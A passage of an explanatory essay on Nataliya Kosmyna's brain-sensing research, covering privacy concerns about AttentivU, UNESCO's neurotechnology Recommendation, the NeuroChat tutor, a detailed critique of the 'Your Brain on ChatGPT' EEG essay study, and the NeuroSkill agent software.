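A device that alerts users when their attention slips could also alert their teachers or managers with very little extra engineering. BrainCo, which made the headband used in the 2019 experiments, had launched a system that gave teachers live readings of their students' attention. Because the index is unreliable for individuals, such a system could report a student who is thinking hard as inattentive and get her into trouble.

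Kosmyna has addressed this objection. In 2019 she and Maes wrote that they hoped "no one will be forced to use this system" at work or school, and that people would decide when to wear it. They intended a commercial version to process its data locally, without storing or sharing it. The glasses have no camera or microphone. Kosmyna also told MIT Open Learning that nobody should wear them all day, because constant focus is neither healthy nor possible.

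On MIT Media Lab's *AttentivU* project page, the team answers a question about videos of a system tracking Chinese schoolchildren's attention in class. They say that AttentivU is a different system, that they are well aware of the potential for misuse, and that they have tested the device only on adults.

These commitments seem sincere, but they apply only to the people who made them. Some of the group's later systems also handle data differently. Brain Switch streams raw EEG to a server, and the robot experiment kept recordings in Google's cloud storage. Researchers can have decent reasons for doing this, and the robot system encrypted its sensitive data and could run offline. Still, these systems show how easily researchers can give up local processing when a more powerful computer would do the job better.

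Kosmyna has also worked on rules for neurotechnology that would apply to everyone. In April 2024, she and other specialists told reporters that consumer neurotechnology was already on sale and that ethical guidance would be vital (Taipei Times, 2024). By then she was in the expert group drafting UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. According to her MIT Media Lab biography, she remains on a UNESCO advisory group for the Recommendation and has served on a UNICEF advisory group on neurotechnology and children.

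Her group wrote only the first version. According to a timeline from Inserm (2026), the French medical research institute, the experts finished it in August 2024 and UNESCO sent it to governments the following month. Representatives of some 80 countries met to negotiate in May 2025, and UNESCO's members adopted the result in November. Neither version can be taken as a statement of Kosmyna's own views. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024), for example, puts medical and assistive uses ahead of "consumer-driven or commercial applications", although most of her work has been on consumer devices.

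According to a summary of the adopted Recommendation by UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, governments should make neurotechnology in workplaces strictly voluntary. Workers should have a say in its introduction, opt in individually and be free to opt out at any time. Employers should not use the data for purposes workers haven't agreed to, or collect it outside working hours. Smedley (2025), writing for the UK commission, adds that UNESCO warns in the Recommendation against using the technology to monitor productivity or profile employees.

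An employer could still offer AttentivU glasses to lorry drivers under these rules, and the summary mentions fatigue monitoring as a possible safety benefit. However, a driver who refuses may worry about losing their job. The summary notes this kind of implicit pressure, but an opt-in form does little to remove it.

The rules for schools are stricter. Healthy children should not use neurotechnology just to improve their performance, which would seem to rule out giving a whole class AttentivU headbands to raise its marks. Medical uses are still allowed, as are well-justified ones such as helping pupils with learning difficulties. In 2019 Kosmyna and Maes planned to study minors and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and a trial with children who have ADHD would probably be allowed. The Recommendation also calls for oversight of school use at every level, partly to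 detect dependency and loss of skills, which are among the long-term effects that the AttentivU experiments did not resolve.

The Recommendation calls for explicit consent or another legal basis before anyone collects, processes or shares neural data, except in life-threatening emergencies. It extends the same protection to other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye tracking and heart rate. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rules by removing the EEG from a device like AttentivU and inferring attention from the eyes alone.

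UNESCO's framework is not legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*). Each government decides whether to turn it into law. Until a government does, only existing privacy, employment and education rules protect its workers and pupils.

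## From attention sensing to the ChatGPT essay study

In June 2025, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and six colleagues released *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a study comparing people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain signals and struggled to quote what they had written. The researchers warned of "cognitive debt", a later loss of mental skill or engagement after relying on an AI tool.

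Several details tie the study to her earlier work. Maes had worked on AttentivU, and Eugene Hauptmann, the study's second author, had worked on the robot and the parabolic flight. Kosmyna and colleagues show a participant wearing an AttentivU headset together with an Enobio, a research cap with 32 electrodes. The calibration included hard arithmetic such as 128 × 56, the same example as in the robot experiment. The team also recorded eye movements but left them out of the paper. However, in their introduction they give educational reasons for the study, especially the fear that students who rely on AI will think less for themselves, and don't mention AttentivU. The idea that AttentivU led to the essay study is therefore an inference.

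### NeuroChat, a tutor that adapts to engagement

Three months before the essay paper, the group had presented a more hopeful way to combine AI with learning. In *NeuroChat*, Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) connected AttentivU's engagement index to a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text. Chatbots usually have only a student's typed words to go on, without the signs of confusion that a human teacher can often see.

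The student wears a Muse 2, a consumer headband with four measuring electrodes. Two minutes of relaxation and two minutes of a word game set a personal minimum and maximum for the engagement score. While the student reads an answer, the software averages the score over the last 15 seconds. It freezes the score when the student starts typing, because typing disturbs the EEG, and adds it invisibly to the next question. The model, GPT-4-turbo, has standing instructions for adjusting its answer to the score, for example by going into more depth, switching to bullet points or offering an analogy.

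Early instructions asked the model to optimise for engagement, and its answers were too casual and upbeat. Baradari and colleagues got better teaching by describing the score as a sign of cognitive load, the demand on working memory. But this made the score's meaning less clear, because elsewhere in the paper they distinguish engagement from cognitive load.

In the experiment, people spent 20 minutes with NeuroChat and 20 with an ordinary chatbot, learning about *Tyrannosaurus rex* and the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China. The researchers didn't tell them that one chatbot responded to their brain activity. The 24 people in the reported results were more engaged with NeuroChat, according to both the EEG and their own ratings, but they learned no more in the short term.

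The EEG result has the same weakness as AttentivU's, because the index that steered the answers was also the outcome measure. The ratings are more convincing. But there was no learning gain, which suggests that higher engagement shouldn't be treated as proof of better learning. By contrast, Kosmyna and Maes reported large gains in test scores for the scarf.

### The essay experiment

In the essay study, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded people's EEG while they wrote, but analysed it only afterwards, so the writers got no feedback from it. They reported data from 54 people, mostly students from five universities around Boston, randomly assigned to three groups of 18. One group could use only GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Another could use any website but no AI, and everyone in it chose Google. The third group had no tools.

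Each person attended three sessions and had 20 minutes in each to write one essay. The questions came from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and included "Is having too many choices a problem?" Eighteen people returned for an optional fourth session, nine from the ChatGPT group and nine from the group without tools. They swapped conditions without warning and wrote again on a topic they had already covered. The study took four months.

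Kosmyna proposed, designed and ran the study, and she and Hauptmann analysed the data. By the time the paper came out, she was also a visiting researcher at Google, whose search engine was used in one of the three conditions. She and her co-authors disclosed this and said they had finished the work before the affiliation began.

People in the ChatGPT group used it in different ways. After the first session, six said they valued it mainly for help with language. Three used it only for translation. By the third session, many were pasting in text with little editing. The Decoder's *ChatGPT might be draining your brain, MIT warns* points out that the researchers don't show how these uses affected brain activity or memory. It also notes that using a tool took up some of the 20 minutes, so the group without tools had more time to think and write.

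### Directed connectivity

The engagement index depends on how strong the waves are at an electrode. In the essay study, the researchers instead measured directed connectivity, a statistical estimate of how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another.

Suppose that signal A equals 0.5 times its previous value plus 0.4 times B's previous value, plus noise, while B depends only on its own past. B's past then helps to predict A, so the method finds a connection from B to A. It finds none from A to B, because A's past doesn't help to predict B.

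Kosmyna and colleagues fitted models of this type to one-second windows for every pair of electrodes, usually with about five previous samples, which cover a hundredth of a second. They converted each model into a strength at every frequency, the directed transfer function (DTF). Then they multiplied it by partial coherence (γ²), a measure of how closely two signals vary together after allowing for others:

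dDTF(B→A) = DTF(B→A) × γ²(A, B)

The resulting measure, the dynamic directed transfer function (dDTF), shows how signals predict one another, but it doesn't establish that one brain area sends information to another. Because the skull blurs the signals, two electrodes may pick up the same source. The researchers also modelled each pair of signals separately, so a third area that drives both can make them appear linked. The results for the slowest waves need extra caution because one cycle can last five seconds, far longer than the time window.

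The two measures also use alpha and theta activity differently. More alpha or theta power lowers a person's score on the engagement index, whereas Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted stronger alpha and theta connectivity in the essay study as a sign of deeper thinking. These interpretations are compatible because power and connectivity are different quantities. But the researchers didn't examine band power in the essay study, so it is unknown whether AttentivU's index would have ranked the groups in the same order.

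Overall, connectivity was strongest without tools, weaker with a search engine and weakest with ChatGPT. In the alpha band, for example, the link from an electrode at the left rear of the head to one over the right temple averaged 0.053 without tools and 0.009 with ChatGPT. The researchers counted 79 significant alpha connections for the group without tools and 42 for the ChatGPT group, and the theta counts were 65 and 29. They concluded that unaided writers had to search their memories and plan more, while ChatGPT did part of that work for its users.

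In January 2026, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues challenged this interpretation in *Commentary on Kosmyna*. They praised the dataset but argued that lower connectivity does not necessarily mean less engagement and could instead reflect shifts of attention, a different strategy or lower motivation. Kosmyna and colleagues themselves give an explanation that seems closer to skill than disengagement, attributing the ChatGPT group's falling connectivity over the sessions to growing familiarity and "neural efficiency".

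The ranking is also less consistent than the abstract implies. Stanković and colleagues note that the ChatGPT group had more significant beta connections than the group without tools, and stronger connectivity than the search group in some bands. A connection counted as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the totals don't measure the absolute strength of brain activity.

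A more basic problem is the number of tests. With about 1,000 pairs of electrodes tested in each band, around 50 would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but Stanković and colleagues could not tell whether they had done so consistently. If they hadn't, a large share of the 121 alpha connections could be false positives.

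The sample was small too. Stanković and colleagues estimate that the design needed about 159 people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The more common target of 80 percent would still require about 100. Statistically significant effects in low-powered studies also tend to look larger than they really are.

### Quoting and ownership

After each session, the researchers asked people to quote a sentence from their essay without looking at it and to say how much of the essay was theirs. The table gives counts out of the 18 people in each group.

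| | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted correctly, session 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly, session 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly, session 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

The quoting gap in session 1 is the paper's strongest result. It is far too large to blame on chance and doesn't depend on EEG. But it means less than many headlines suggested, because people remember a sentence better when they have composed it, and some of the ChatGPT users hadn't composed theirs. By session 2 everyone knew they would be asked for a quote, and 14 ChatGPT users could give one. In session 3, six ChatGPT users failed, compared with two in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this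 size.

Stanković and colleagues add that sentences from ChatGPT may be more complex and so harder to recite. They also doubt that reciting one sentence shows much about learning. The interviewers also asked people to summarise their main arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but the paper doesn't include those results.

The search group relied on an external tool but quoted about as well as people who had none, which does not fit well with the idea that more outside help causes more forgetting.

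The ChatGPT group reported clearly the lowest ownership of their essays only in session 3, when one person claimed none of the essay and two claimed 10 to 20 percent. In session 1, more ChatGPT users than search users claimed full ownership, although three ChatGPT users and no search users said the essay wasn't theirs at all. The session 1 figures also leave out several people's answers. Stanković and colleagues point out that someone who says half an essay belongs to ChatGPT may be accurately describing how they wrote it, rather than expressing a weakened sense of control over their own thinking.

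### The fourth session and cognitive debt

Kosmyna and colleagues define cognitive debt as a condition in which repeated reliance on systems such as LLMs replaces the effort that independent thinking requires. The person saves effort at first but later has weaker critical inquiry, less creativity and greater vulnerability to manipulation. Evidence of cognitive debt must show that difficulties continue after people stop using ChatGPT, not just that they poorly recall an essay it has just written. The claim therefore depends heavily on the 18 people in session 4.

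The paper gives two incompatible versions of their quoting results. In the results section, only one of the nine people who had just switched to ChatGPT quoted correctly, against seven of the nine who had just stopped using it. The discussion gives the same percentages with the groups reversed. Stanković and colleagues noticed the discrepancy, which changes the meaning of the whole session. If the results section is right, people forget text that ChatGPT has helped them write but do well again as soon as they write alone. If the discussion is right, the problem continues after they stop using ChatGPT, as cognitive debt would predict. The version in the results section fits better with session 1, but only the underlying data can settle which is correct.

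A less publicised result gives the idea more support. All nine people who had written without tools recognised all three of their earlier topics, while only three of the nine former ChatGPT users did. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that the ChatGPT users had formed weaker memories of the earlier sessions, though it doesn't show that they had become worse at thinking or writing.

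The EEG evidence from session 4 is ambiguous. Former ChatGPT users had lower alpha and beta connectivity than the unaided group had in its third session, but higher than that group had in its first. The former ChatGPT users were writing without tools for the first time in the study, so the unaided group's first session is arguably the fairer comparison, and it shows no sign of a deficit. Practice could explain why the unaided group's connectivity was higher by session 3.

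Both the human teachers and an AI judge also gave high scores to the essays by former ChatGPT users. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the ChatGPT group did worse "at all levels: neural, linguistic, scoring". Kosmyna and colleagues found that these essays covered a narrower set of ideas, but they call this finding preliminary and say it needs a larger sample.

Stanković and colleagues recommend adding participants who keep the same tool in the final session while returning to a familiar topic. Without them, researchers can't separate the effects of switching tools from those of writing about the same topic twice.

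### What Kosmyna has said about the study

Kosmyna and her co-authors had acknowledged several limits before the critique appeared. They had few participants, who came from neighbouring universities. They tested only ChatGPT and only essay writing, did not separate planning from drafting, and could not locate activity deep in the brain. They wrote that the findings "may not generalize across tasks". These caveats do not address the reversed quoting results or the unclear statistical corrections. In August 2026, the MIT Media Lab still listed the paper as a preprint, meaning a paper released before peer review.

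On the study's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2025), she and Hauptmann ask readers to treat all the conclusions "with caution and as preliminary". They list articles from outlets such as The New York Times and Le Monde as coverage that "did not make sensationalist claims and headlines". The abstract there is also milder, referring to a need to explore "any potential changes in learning skills" where the paper refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills".

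Her objection to sensational headlines is fair, but the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "Accumulation of Cognitive Debt," which overstates the evidence if taken at face value.

Kosmyna and colleagues recommend that schools delay AI use until learners have done enough thinking of their own. A pupil might draft an essay alone and then ask ChatGPT for improvements. They base this partly on participants who first wrote without tools and showed higher connectivity when they later used ChatGPT. The advice is sensible and easy to follow, but the study is weak support for it. The researchers did not measure how either order affected students' learning over a school year, and the higher connectivity could reflect the effort of using an unfamiliar tool.

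They also called for long-term studies before people accept LLMs as a "net positive".

### NeuroSkill and agents that wait

Kosmyna has continued to build AI systems that respond to their users' brain activity. In *NeuroSkill™* (March 2026), she and Hauptmann released open-source software that gives an AI agent (a program that uses an LLM to carry out tasks) a running description of its user's state. They cite the essay study as one of their reasons for concern about LLMs.

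A consumer headset sends signals to the user's computer. A model trained on EEG converts each stretch of signal into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar recordings. The user labels some moments in ordinary words, such as "working" or "quick break", and the software can search for earlier moments with similar signals. A companion program, NeuroLoop, passes the relevant findings to an LLM. If the user types "I feel sad", NeuroLoop retrieves their current readings and recent labels before replying, and it may offer a guided exercise.

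Kosmyna and Hauptmann give the example of a traveller who is stranded at an airport and about to miss a family celebration. Advice to take a deep breath might make the traveller angrier. Over time, the agent could learn from past reactions when to offer help and when to stay quiet.

That would require reliable readings of anger and stress from a few electrodes, and the paper contains no user study. Similar signals can also accompany different states, so a close match with an earlier moment labelled "working" doesn't prove the person is working now.

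NeuroSkill can run entirely offline, which protects privacy better than the group's systems that sent EEG data to a server. If users connect a commercial LLM, that company's terms apply to their data. Kosmyna and Hauptmann oppose using NeuroSkill through parental controls because that would take away students' autonomy.

Their promise to avoid any "influence over a user's free will" is harder to keep. When users mention how they feel, the demonstration version of NeuroLoop always tries to guide them towards an action, and it can insist on an exercise if the situation seems serious. The authors acknowledge that systems like this could themselves lead to cognitive debt, social isolation or depression.

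The robot assistant on her Google Research profile holds its messages while the user's workload is high. Unlike NeuroChat, which changes the content of an AI's answers, it changes only the timing of messages. Kosmyna and her co-authors argue that AI agents often interrupt people at bad moments, which overloads them and harms their work.

An unreliable signal probably does less harm when it is used to time messages. If the software mistakes a frown for concentration, a routine message arrives late, although urgent messages would need a way to bypass the delay. The system also makes delegation look better than the essay study did. Leaving tasks to other agents may be worthwhile when the work is routine, but not when the user was supposed to learn from it.
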